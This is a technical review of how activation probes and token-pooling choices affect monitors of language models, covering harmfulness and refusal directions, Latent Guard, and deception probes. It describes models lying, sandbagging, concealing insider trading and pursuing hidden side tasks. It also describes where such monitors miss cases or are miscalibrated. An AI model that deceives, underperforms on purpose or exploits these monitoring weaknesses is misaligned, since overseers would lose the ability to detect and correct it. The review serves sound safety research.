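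The results changed when one model read text that another had written. Alignment rose and fell in a regular pattern as Qwen3-14B moved from a generic opening to repeating the prompt, recalling facts and describing the scene. The pattern disappeared when OLMo3-7B-Think processed the same text. When Qwen3-14B read OLMo's text, averaging over more tokens improved alignment at first and then made it worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later text conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. For example, OLMo had placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario. But OLMo got better alignment from Qwen3's text than from its own. A pooling rule chosen on a model's own replies may therefore need retesting if the monitor runs on a second model that reads those replies.

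Tokens with little content can also matter. Wang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode and inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of its answers. Alignment rose sharply at these words, although they contain no information about the image. A token mask that removes stock phrases could therefore also remove useful hidden states.

The comparison between 0.410 and 0.184 probably overstates the advantage of generated tokens. Both figures come from the final layer, but Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens work best at intermediate layers. The instruction to imagine the scene also made the model more likely to write about what the test measured, whereas a chatbot deceiving a user would have no similar instruction to describe its deception.

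### What the mean leaves out

Hara and colleagues measured how often embedding models give two texts similar means although their token vectors are spread out differently. For two texts with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, scaled to length 1, and token covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, they define two distances:

$$d_\mu = \tfrac14\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2\rVert^2$$

$$d_\Sigma = \tfrac14\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right)$$

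The first is the distance between the means, and the second is the distance between the spreads. Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The collapse score is

$$(1 - d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

The collapse score is high when two texts have similar means but different spreads, which is when averaging loses the most information about how they differ. Suppose the tokens of one text vary only along one axis, with a variance of 1, and those of another vary by the same amount along a second axis. The difference in spread, $d_\Sigma$, is then 0.5. If the two texts have the same mean, the collapse score is also 0.5. If their means are at right angles, the difference in means, $d_\mu$, is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.25, because the means already distinguish the texts.

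Hara and colleagues compared every pair among 1,000 Wikipedia texts. The average similarity score was 0.396 with BERT and 0.018 with GTE, an embedding model made by fine-tuning BERT. One unrelated pair consisted of a sentence about Virginia Woolf's novel *Night and Day* and another about the family of a man born on Prince Edward Island. Its score was 0.618 with BERT and 0.024 with GTE.

Fine-tuning sometimes raised the score. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313, compared with 0.242 for the model it was built on. On a second set of texts, taken from web search results, fine-tuning raised the scores of both all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and nomic-embed-text-v1.5. Across all 12 models, those with lower scores tended to perform better on a benchmark of 41 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Four of the 12 were the original models without embedding training, so some of this correlation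 may arise because training improves both numbers.

The scores are low largely because token vectors cluster. In GTE, the vectors within a text lie close to their mean, so averaging them discards little information about their spread. Hara and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning causes this clustering because it rewards a useful mean, but they do not establish the exact mechanism. All their models have fewer than 140 million parameters, and none is a chat model. A probe on a chat model could use the covariance of the token vectors as well as their mean, which would keep some of the information about spread.

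### How far the results apply to monitors

The success of mean pooling in Gemini Embedding 2 is weak evidence for using mean pooling in a probe. A monitored chat model is more like BERT before embedding training than like GTE. Its developers train it to write good replies, and nothing in that training rewards a useful average or a last token that summarises the text. They also can't switch to bidirectional attention for monitoring, because the monitor has to read the hidden states the model used while writing.

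Fitting a probe makes up for part of this difference. In Reimers and Gurevych's experiment, logistic regression reached almost the same accuracy with two very unequal pooling rules, without any change to BERT. The choice of pooling may matter more for a difference of means, which does not reweight the dimensions.

Embedding benchmarks mostly reward similarity between whole texts, whereas a monitor has to detect one property. "I saw who broke your vase" and "I did not see who broke your vase" should both turn up in a search for broken vases, but one may be honest and the other a lie. The best pooling rule can also depend on the property. Hazenoot and colleagues suggest that the last token was sufficient for environmental content because this was the easiest of their three concepts to detect.

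A probe can be unreliable even when the embeddings are good. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* tested probes on several trained embedding models, and the probes did not generalize from one collection of language learners' texts to another.

The mean is especially good at preserving what all parts of a text have in common. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove this for a text of $k$ sentences whose vectors all have length 1. If $C$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between pairs of sentences, the average cosine between the pooled vector and the individual sentences is

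$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}\,C}$$

The formula gives 0.91 for ten similar sentences with $C = 0.2$ and 0.32 for ten unrelated sentences at right angles to each other. It assumes that the text's vector is a plain average of separate sentence vectors, which is not how a transformer works, so Gao and colleagues also tested real embeddings of 600 groups of ten sentences from scientific papers. The text's embedding was further from its sentences when they were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

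However, a text can stay on one topic and still contain a single lie. Suppose each sentence vector has one entry for topic and one for falsehood. In a ten-sentence reply, nine true sentences have the vector (1, 0) and one false sentence has (1, 1). The reply's mean vector is (1, 0.1), compared with (1, 0) for an entirely truthful reply. The cosine between the two means is 0.995, so a search engine would treat the replies as almost identical, which is appropriate for search. A deception probe has to detect the difference of 0.1 in the falsehood entry, which it can do only if truthful replies vary by much less than that in the same entry.

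## Harmfulness and refusal read at two token positions

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harm and refusal usually occur together. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may represent the harm in the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or a mixture of the two. This depends largely on the token at which the hidden states are read, and moving the readout by a few tokens can change what the direction represents.

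### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction for each combination of layer and template token after the instruction, using the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions.

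They then tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind. A good candidate had to make the model refuse harmless instructions when they added it to the hidden states, and stop it from refusing harmful ones when they removed it, with little other change in behaviour. Removing a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 means subtracting each hidden state's component along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h$$

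In each model, a single direction could do both. Adding its direction made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga "can be dangerous".

The training examples differed in harmfulness, but the direction was selected for its effect on refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers nevertheless often assumed the direction represented harmfulness and used it to score requests. Other directions also affect refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were steered along 11 refusal directions, the most common type of refusal varied with the direction.

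### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at two positions in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The first position is the last token of the user's instruction, and the second is the last token of the whole prompt, a few template tokens later and just before the reply. Both hidden states can draw on the entire request. The comparison was motivated by an earlier observation that the models refused harmful instructions much less often without the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

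To tell harm and refusal apart, they needed requests where the two don't match. They sorted plain requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it accepted formed two reference clusters. Zhao and colleagues then checked which cluster the mismatched requests were closer to:

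| Mismatched group | Closer cluster at the instruction's last token | Closer cluster at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the instruction's last token, the requests grouped by harmfulness. At the prompt's last token, they grouped by what the model did.

The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for the last three tokens of the instruction and all the template tokens after it. Only the readout at the instruction's last token classified both mismatched groups correctly by harmfulness in every model. Reading one token away could therefore give a different result.

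Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, question some of the labels behind this result. For the instruction's last token, Zhao and colleagues labelled requests by whether the model accepted them in a run without the later template tokens. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this run on 18 models, refusals fell mostly because replies became incoherent, and compliance did not rise. With Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as "accepted" rose from 39 to 226, but most of the added replies did not comply. Some requests in that group may therefore not be mismatched.

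Zhao and colleagues acknowledge a second possible explanation for the grouping at the prompt's last token. The model may have misclassified some requests, for example accepting a harmful one because it represented the request as harmless. The hidden states could then still be grouped by harmfulness as the model represents it. Ruling this out requires an intervention.

### The reply inversion task

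The difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the instruction's last token gives a harmfulness direction, while the refusal direction comes from the prompt's last token. Zhao and colleagues reported a cosine of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap slightly.

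A low cosine does not prove that two directions work independently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that even orthogonal directions may not be independent when researchers intervene on them.

Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the refusal rate could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed the reply inversion task. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for a word of agreement. Their two examples illustrate the pattern:

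| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. Steering along the refusal direction mostly did not change that answer for harmless requests, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that it does not affect the model's judgement of harm.

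The cake example is weak evidence for that conclusion, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that steering towards refusal would make more likely. The bomb example is more informative. If adding the refusal direction increased the model's judgement of harm, the answer should have stayed "Certainly", but it became "No". The task shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction has no effect on the judgement of harm.

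In an online discussion of the paper, a reader questioned the use of "refusal rate" in the plot of this task. Elsewhere the term meant the share of replies containing phrases such as "Sorry", but here it seemed to mean the share of "No" answers. The reader argued that a model that answers "No" has answered the question, so the refusal direction had failed to produce a refusal.

One of the paper's authors confirmed that the plot showed the rate of "No". The author replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes a function, which is to make the model output words with the sense of refusal, and that the context determines which words. That function may be shallower than a decision not to answer. The author expected that, without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the model would decline to answer in some cases and say something like "No" in others. The objection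 makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but does not affect its contrast with the harmfulness direction.

### Latent Guard

A monitor matters most for harmful requests that the model is about to answer. At the prompt's last token, the model's activations for these requests tend to resemble those for harmless ones, so a monitor reading that token can track whether the model will refuse and miss harm that was detectable a few tokens earlier.

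Zhao and colleagues therefore built a monitor called Latent Guard, which reads the instruction's last token. Mishra and colleagues, who reimplemented it, give the details. At each layer $\ell$, Latent Guard calculates

$$g_\ell = \cos(h_\ell, a_\ell) - \cos(h_\ell, b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the request's hidden state, $a_\ell$ is the average hidden state of 100 harmful requests that the model refused, and $b_\ell$ is the average for 100 harmless requests that it answered. The request's score is the mean of $g_\ell$ over all layers, counting the first layer's input as an additional layer. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is at least zero.

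On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75 per cent of harmful requests written in a persuasive style. Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe text, correctly classified 17.8 per cent. The comparison is fair only if both have the same false positive rate.

### Newer models

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the separation holds in 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, Gemma 4 and OLMo 3 models. They wanted to know whether a score follows the request or the decision of the particular model that processes it. For two models $A$ and $B$, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which the score from $A$ predicts $A$'s own refusals on these requests, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for $B$. Their statistic is

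$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both scores depended only on the request, and in the same way, they would rank the requests identically. The two models have opposite refusal labels on these requests, so the two AUROCs would add to 1 and $\Pi$ would be 0. A positive $\Pi$ means the scores follow each model's own decisions. For comparison, the probability that a model's first reply token begins a refusal had a $\Pi$ of 0.45.

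The table gives median results for Latent Guard at both positions. The last two rows come from a harder test set of 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones look more innocent and harmless ones more suspicious.

| Measure | Instruction's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the model's own refusals, harmful requests only | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, among requests that other models refuse equally often | 0.59 | 0.76 |
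| $\Pi$ | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| AUROC for harmfulness, reworded requests | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Harmful reworded requests caught | 23% | 44% |

In the first three rows, the score at the later position follows the model's decision much more closely than the score at the earlier position, which supports Zhao and colleagues. The earlier position separates harmfulness from refusal less clearly for harmless requests, where its score still followed mistaken refusals in 6 of the 15 models.

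Latent Guard wrongly flagged a harmless request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph, but at different tokens for two models. For Llama-3-8B, which answered the request, it flagged the request only at the instruction's last token, apparently because of the word "murder". For Gemma-3-12B, which refused, it flagged the request only at the prompt's last token, making the same mistake as the model.

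In the last two rows, the earlier position does not make a better monitor. Mishra and colleagues set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. The models refused 32 per cent of the harmful requests, more than Latent Guard flagged at the instruction's last token. Llama Guard 3 flagged 39.5 per cent and did better than the original version of Latent Guard on every model, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found that Latent Guard did better on Qwen2.

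More training data helped a linear probe at the instruction's last token, but with 2,000 examples per class it still caught only 31.5 per cent. A classifier that used sentence embeddings of the same requests, with no access to the chat model, caught 32.7 per cent. On test data from the same sources as the training data, the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at both positions, so that test could not have shown any of these differences.

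At the prompt's last token, Latent Guard caught more harmful requests than the models refused, but the gap is partly due to how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched for standard phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or unrecognised refusals. Much of Latent Guard's advantage may therefore come from catching the requests that led to these replies.

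What a probe measures also depends on its training data and layer, not only on token position. Latent Guard's two training classes differ in both harm and refusal. When Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes at the prompt's last token on more examples, labelled only by harm, $\Pi$ on the reworded requests fell from 0.25 to 0.12. The probes also lost their advantage over the model's refusals. In the first 40 per cent of layers, the score at the prompt's last token was as independent of the model's decision as the score at the instruction's last token.

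### When the harmfulness reading is also low

The case for reading the earlier position depends on whether a model often represents requests as harmful and still answers them. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this on Gemma-4-31B-IT with 647 harmful requests, each in three wordings that stated the same aim more or less openly. The model answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect.

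Karne rebuilt Latent Guard and set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Among the indirect requests, it caught 66 per cent of those the model refused but only 24 per cent of those the model answered, because answered requests had lower harmfulness readings at the instruction's last token. Their readings averaged 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the level for ordinary conversations, depending on the wording, which is below the threshold of 2.1. Readings for refused requests averaged 3.1 to 4.9.

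Softer wording lowered both the harmfulness reading and the chance of refusal. This is compatible with the low $\Pi$ that Mishra and colleagues found, because a score can be independent of one model's decision and still depend on the wording that makes models in general refuse. For many of these requests, moving the readout back to the instruction would not recover a strong signal.

The earlier position has an advantage when later training weakens a model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models after further training on harmless data, which can have this effect. In OLMo-2-13B, the AUROC for harmfulness stayed above 0.999. The signal hardly changed at the last token of the request or in the mean over the request, but fell sharply at a template token. Mean pooling over the request alone may therefore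 keep the harmfulness signal, whereas a mask that includes later template tokens could mix in the model's decision about whether to refuse.

### Layers, replies and reasoning

The overlap between the two directions varies with the layer and the model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine between the directions in Llama-3.1-8B peaked around layer 12 and was much lower in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network. However, in a comparison of five model families, they describe the directions as most distinct in Llama and Gemma and more entangled in Mistral and Qwen. A cosine from one layer of Llama 2 is therefore a poor guide to the overlap in other models.

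Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the mean over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Some requests designed to get past a model's safeguards had a low harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction and a higher one once the model began to write a harmful answer. Monitoring the reply can catch cases that monitoring the prompt misses, but only after the model has started to answer. Part of the rise may reflect the words of the reply, because the harmfulness direction came from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones.

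In models that reason before they answer, refusal may form long after the prompt ends. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tracked six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models through their reasoning. Harmfulness remained readable throughout, but the layers added little refusal-related information a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. A strong refusal signal appeared only where the answer began. A monitor meant to anticipate refusal may therefore need to read the first token of the answer, which can come hundreds of tokens after the prompt.

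## Deception probes that change their verdict with the tokens averaged

Deception probes usually run on the model's reply because a lie, unlike a harmful request, doesn't exist until the model replies. The reply can be hundreds of tokens long, and the lie may take up only a few of them, so whoever designs the probe has to decide how much weight to give the rest.

### Fitting a probe on paired instructions

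*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known deception probe, built for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its training data are pairs of conversations that differ only in the opening instruction, which tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other. The researchers write the same factual statement into the assistant's reply in both conversations. The probe is a logistic regression trained to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model received.

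*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains why the fit leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. A reply that stops at "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe can't learn to detect false sentences. It has to rely on how the instruction has changed the hidden states.

When the probe runs, it scores every token of the reply, except any reasoning before the answer, and reports the mean. The probe is fitted on fragments of single sentences, so the tokens used for fitting are very different from those in whole replies, which may contain dialogue or lists.

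Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on role-play, on a simulated trader that conceals insider trading, and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught at least 96 per cent of the deceptive ones, according to Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*

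Later versions of this probe don't all use the same tokens. Natarajan and colleagues use every token up to five tokens before the end of the statement. Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words and fit the probe only on the last five tokens of what remains. Both describe their method as following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

### One ranking, several catch rates

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published catch rate only by copying a step in the released code that differs from the described method. The described method averages the token scores within each ordinary chat reply and sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of replies exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens from all the replies and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. When they followed the description, the share of deceptive role-play replies caught fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. The probe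 and its AUROC were the same in both cases.

The described method gives the higher threshold, which is odd because average scores usually vary less than single-token scores. Short replies are one possible explanation. Suppose 980 replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and 20 replies have five tokens each, all scoring 2. The high-scoring tokens are only 0.05 per cent of the total, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0. A threshold just above 0 would flag 2 per cent of the replies, twice the intended rate.

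In a second replication on the same model, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reported an AUROC of 0.963 on role-play and a catch rate of 86.7 per cent. Catch rates for nominally the same probe at the same false positive rate have been 96, 86.7 and 73.2 per cent.

The false positive rate also refers to ordinary chat, which says little about honest replies in the situation being monitored. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* gives figures for a similar probe on Qwen3-VL-8B that make this clear. At the 1 per cent threshold the probe caught 90.1 per cent of deceptive role-play replies, although its AUROC on role-play was only 0.817. If $t$ is the share of deceptive replies above the threshold and $f$ the share of honest role-play replies above it, then

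$$\text{AUROC} \ge t\,(1 - f)$$

because every deceptive reply above the threshold outranks every honest reply below it. With $t = 0.901$, $f$ must be at least 0.09. The probe therefore flagged at least 9 per cent of the honest role-play replies, nine times the nominal rate.

Small changes in the threshold can matter as much as the choice of calibration data. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports on GLM-4.7-Flash while that model read the work of Gemini agents. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Tightening the threshold from a 2 per cent false positive rate to 1 per cent reduced the share of falsifying runs it caught from 56.8 to 18.9 per cent.

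### Asking the model whether it lied

Instead of averaging over the reply, a monitor can add a question after it, such as "was your response deceptive?", and read the hidden states over the question. The question is the same in every conversation, so the probe reads the same words whatever the reply's length or format. Through attention, those hidden states can still draw on the whole reply. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this with the probe they had fitted on factual statements.

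Cooney and colleagues instead asked models a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?", and trained a probe on the hidden state of the token where the model answers yes or no. Some of the training conversations contain a lie and a confession, and others a lie and a denial, so the word "no" alone does not determine the label.

They compared this follow-up probe with their version of the averaging probe on trivia answers from open models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Half of the answers were given under instructions to lie. They scored each probe by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The median scores were close, at 0.84 for the averaging probe and 0.82 for the follow-up probe, but results on individual models differed a great deal. On Gemma-4-31B, the averaging probe scored 0.95 and the follow-up probe 0.68.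 On Qwen3.5-122B, the follow-up probe scored higher, with 0.92 against 0.86.

Both probes did worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. The median AUROC was 0.75 for each probe, but balanced accuracy was 0.65 for the follow-up probe and 0.52 for the averaging probe, barely above chance. The averaging probe still scored many of these lies higher than honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary chat separated the two poorly.

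A similar pattern appeared in a July 2026 lie-detection competition described by EleutherAI, a research group that took part. Two of the organisers' baseline probes, labelled "mean" and "followup", averaged AUROCs of 0.644 and 0.632 over six combinations of model and dataset. In two of the six, one probe scored above the chance level of 0.5 and the other below it. On one dataset with a Qwen model, the mean probe scored 0.617 and the followup probe 0.480, while with a Gemma model they scored 0.464 and 0.583.

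The strongest recent results also use follow-up questions. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, put both possible answers into the model's mouth, one after the other, and subtract the scores:

$$s_{\text{contrast}} = s(\text{No}) - s(\text{Yes})$$

When a model is asked whether it did anything the user had not requested, "No" is a lie if it sabotaged its task and "Yes" is false if it did not. Anything in the conversation that raises the probe's scores for both answers equally, such as a topic the probe reacts to, does not change the difference between the two scores.

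On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent may pursue a hidden second goal, the best probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. Their probes also worked well on the kind of hidden goals where those of Cooney and colleagues had failed. The improvement can't be attributed to the choice of tokens, because Hollinsworth and colleagues also used 163,016 training transcripts and a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers.

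The wording of a follow-up question can also affect the results. On BashArena, where the agent's tasks run longer, asking about anything the user had not requested led to false positives, so Hollinsworth and colleagues switched to a question about "a hidden side task". Cooney and colleagues found smaller differences on average between three wordings, with medians of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, though accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 ranged from 0.73 to 0.87.

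### A role-play probe tested on sandbagging

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported some errors in which the token scores looked reasonable but their mean was misleading. A short lie in a long reply can cause this, because averaging over the whole reply dilutes the high scores on the lie's tokens.

Averaging over tokens can also give misleading scores when the monitored replies differ in format from the training replies. An experiment from September 2026 tested this after probes fitted on role-play replies had ranked sandbagging replies backwards in all five models tested, which had 1 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so honest replies usually got higher deception scores. The role-play replies were free dialogue, whereas the sandbagging replies were answers to multiple-choice questions, with reasoning and tags that marked their parts. Averaging over all these tokens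 might have made the probe respond to format.

To test the idea, the experimenter replaced each sandbagging reply with the fixed sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option the original reply had chosen, and kept the label the same. One probe used the mean over the whole reply for both fitting and scoring, and another used the mean over the last four tokens.

Exploratory runs on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B came first, and the choice of four tokens came from the Llama run. The experimenter then froze the protocol and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had played no part in designing the follow-up. Each probe was a logistic regression on 287 role-play replies, with pooled vectors scaled to unit length. The test set had 912 sandbagging replies, each in both formats:

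| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The main measure, chosen in advance, was the difference between the two changes:

$$0.207 - (-0.192) \approx 0.400$$

The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found that the code had treated the second part of some training replies as a new message. Correcting this changed the difference only slightly, to 0.395.

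The uniform format therefore helped the whole-reply probe but hurt the probe on the last four tokens, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the format's effect. The last four tokens did better than the whole reply on the original replies but worse on the fixed sentence. None of the four AUROCs would be high enough for a monitor.

Each rule had its own fitted probe, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the scoring. Separating them takes all four combinations of fitting and scoring, as in the earlier toy example of bulleted lists, but this experiment has only the two in which fitting and scoring match. The other two would score the last four tokens with the whole-reply direction, and the whole reply with the last-four-token direction.

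The fixed sentence also changed much more than the format. It removed the reasoning that revealed the sandbagging, and it always put the answer near the end, where the last-four rule takes its tokens. The experimenter tried only one such sentence. Removing just the tags had not really improved the results in the exploratory runs, so the tags alone probably did not cause the reversal.

The test data also mix up deception with subject matter. The questions came from two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers general academic subjects, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge. Only 21 of the deceptive replies answered MMLU questions, and only 29 of the honest ones answered WMDP questions. The benchmark alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946. The probe's AUROC of 0.221 might therefore mean that it gives low scores to questions about dangerous subjects, whether or not the model is sandbagging.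 The opposite changes also appeared within each benchmark, but the smaller classes have so few examples that this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

The evidence for this result comes from only one model family. In the exploratory run on Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence had almost no effect on the whole-reply probe. The small models also processed replies written by Llama-3.3-70B, so none of them was itself sandbagging. The interval of 0.350 to 0.448 accounts only for variation in the choice of test replies, because the two probes stayed fixed. Refitting them on other role-play data could move the result further.

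### A small share of the variance

A much larger experiment suggests that the choice of tokens hardly matters. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT with different instruction pairs, layers, training statements and tokens. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

| Choice | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
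|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The wording of the instructions can even reverse a probe's ranking of honest and deceptive responses. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, the default instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374. Instructions about giving convenient answers under pressure raised it to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the results, so the gain is partly due to selection. Still, a developer with time to improve only one part of this kind of deception probe should probably choose the instructions.

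The share of variance due to a choice is, in the simplest case,

$$\frac{\sum_g n_g\,(\bar a_g - \bar a)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar a$ is the average over all probes, and $\bar a_g$ is the average over the $n_g$ probes that use option $g$. The formula compares averages, so a choice that raises the AUROC of half the probes and lowers that of the other half by the same amount has a share of zero.

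The sandbagging experiment comes close to this extreme. The formula assigns the reply format about 0.1 per cent of the variation in its four AUROCs, because the average AUROC was 0.399 for the original replies and 0.407 for the fixed sentence. Yet changing the format changed each probe's AUROC by about 0.2, in opposite directions. The pooling rule accounts for 38 per cent, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 62 per cent, meaning that the effect of the format depends on the pooling rule.

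Likewise, the 0.6 per cent for tokens is an average over many instructions, layers and training sets, so the tokens could still matter a great deal in particular combinations of these. Some of these effects may be part of the 23.6 per cent of the variance on Gemma that none of the four choices explained, which also includes noise.

The two experiments also differ in the tokens and datasets they used. Natarajan and colleagues compared the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat template's tokens. None of these options isolates the last words of the reply, as the last-four rule does. They computed the shares on three datasets, none of which included sandbagging. Their result is good evidence that switching among those five options rarely changes much on those datasets, but it doesn't rule out a reversal when both the tokens and the format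 of the replies change.

### Scoring and labelling single tokens

If averaging the token scores hides a short lie, the obvious remedy is to combine the scores another way. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared several ways of doing this for probes fitted on paired instructions in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. They also found that these probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Changing the scoring rule is unlikely to fix this, because if the direction responds to fiction, the tokens of a harmless story will have high scores, and their mean and maximum will be high too.

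In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained a small network to detect hallucinations, where a model states something false without necessarily knowing it. The network computes a set of features for each token and keeps the highest value of each feature. Fujikawa and Sato prove that averaging weakens the training signal when features are active on only a few tokens. If every feature is active on a tenth of the tokens, and its strongest token has the longest hidden state among those active tokens, the squared length of the gradient is at least 100 times as large with the maximum as with the mean. But a larger gradient does not guarantee a more accurate detector. In tests on long answers, their network did better than probes that read a fixed position, but in some cases it only tied with mean pooling.

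Another approach is to label individual tokens. A probe fitted on whole replies learns that a reply contains a lie somewhere, but it won't necessarily give the false words the highest scores. In *Try training token-level probes*, a short experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the words that made a statement false, such as "London" in "the capital of France is London". A probe fitted on these labels responded mostly to the false words. A probe fitted on the mean across tokens gave its highest score to the same token in the true and false versions of a sentence, so it could not show where the error was.

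The token-level probe also did better at classifying whole statements, the mean probe's task, even though it had labels for only 114 statements and the mean probe had more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so the difference may be partly due to chance. *Try training token-level probes* also tested giving every token the label of its whole statement. This worked badly because the first words of a sentence carry no information about whether it will end in a falsehood.

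Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, applied token labels on a much larger scale. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers, and each token took the label of the item it belonged to. The labels are still too coarse for some items. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The training loss therefore combines a term for single tokens with a term for the highest score in each item:

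$$\mathcal L = (1-\omega)\sum_i c_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i) + \omega\sum_s \ell\!\left(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probe's estimate for token $i$, $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels of the token and the item, $\ell$ is the usual loss for a binary label, and $c_i$ gives more weight to tokens inside an item. During training $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The probe first learns from every token, and later only has to give a high estimate to one revealing token in each false item while keeping its estimates low for all tokens in a true item.
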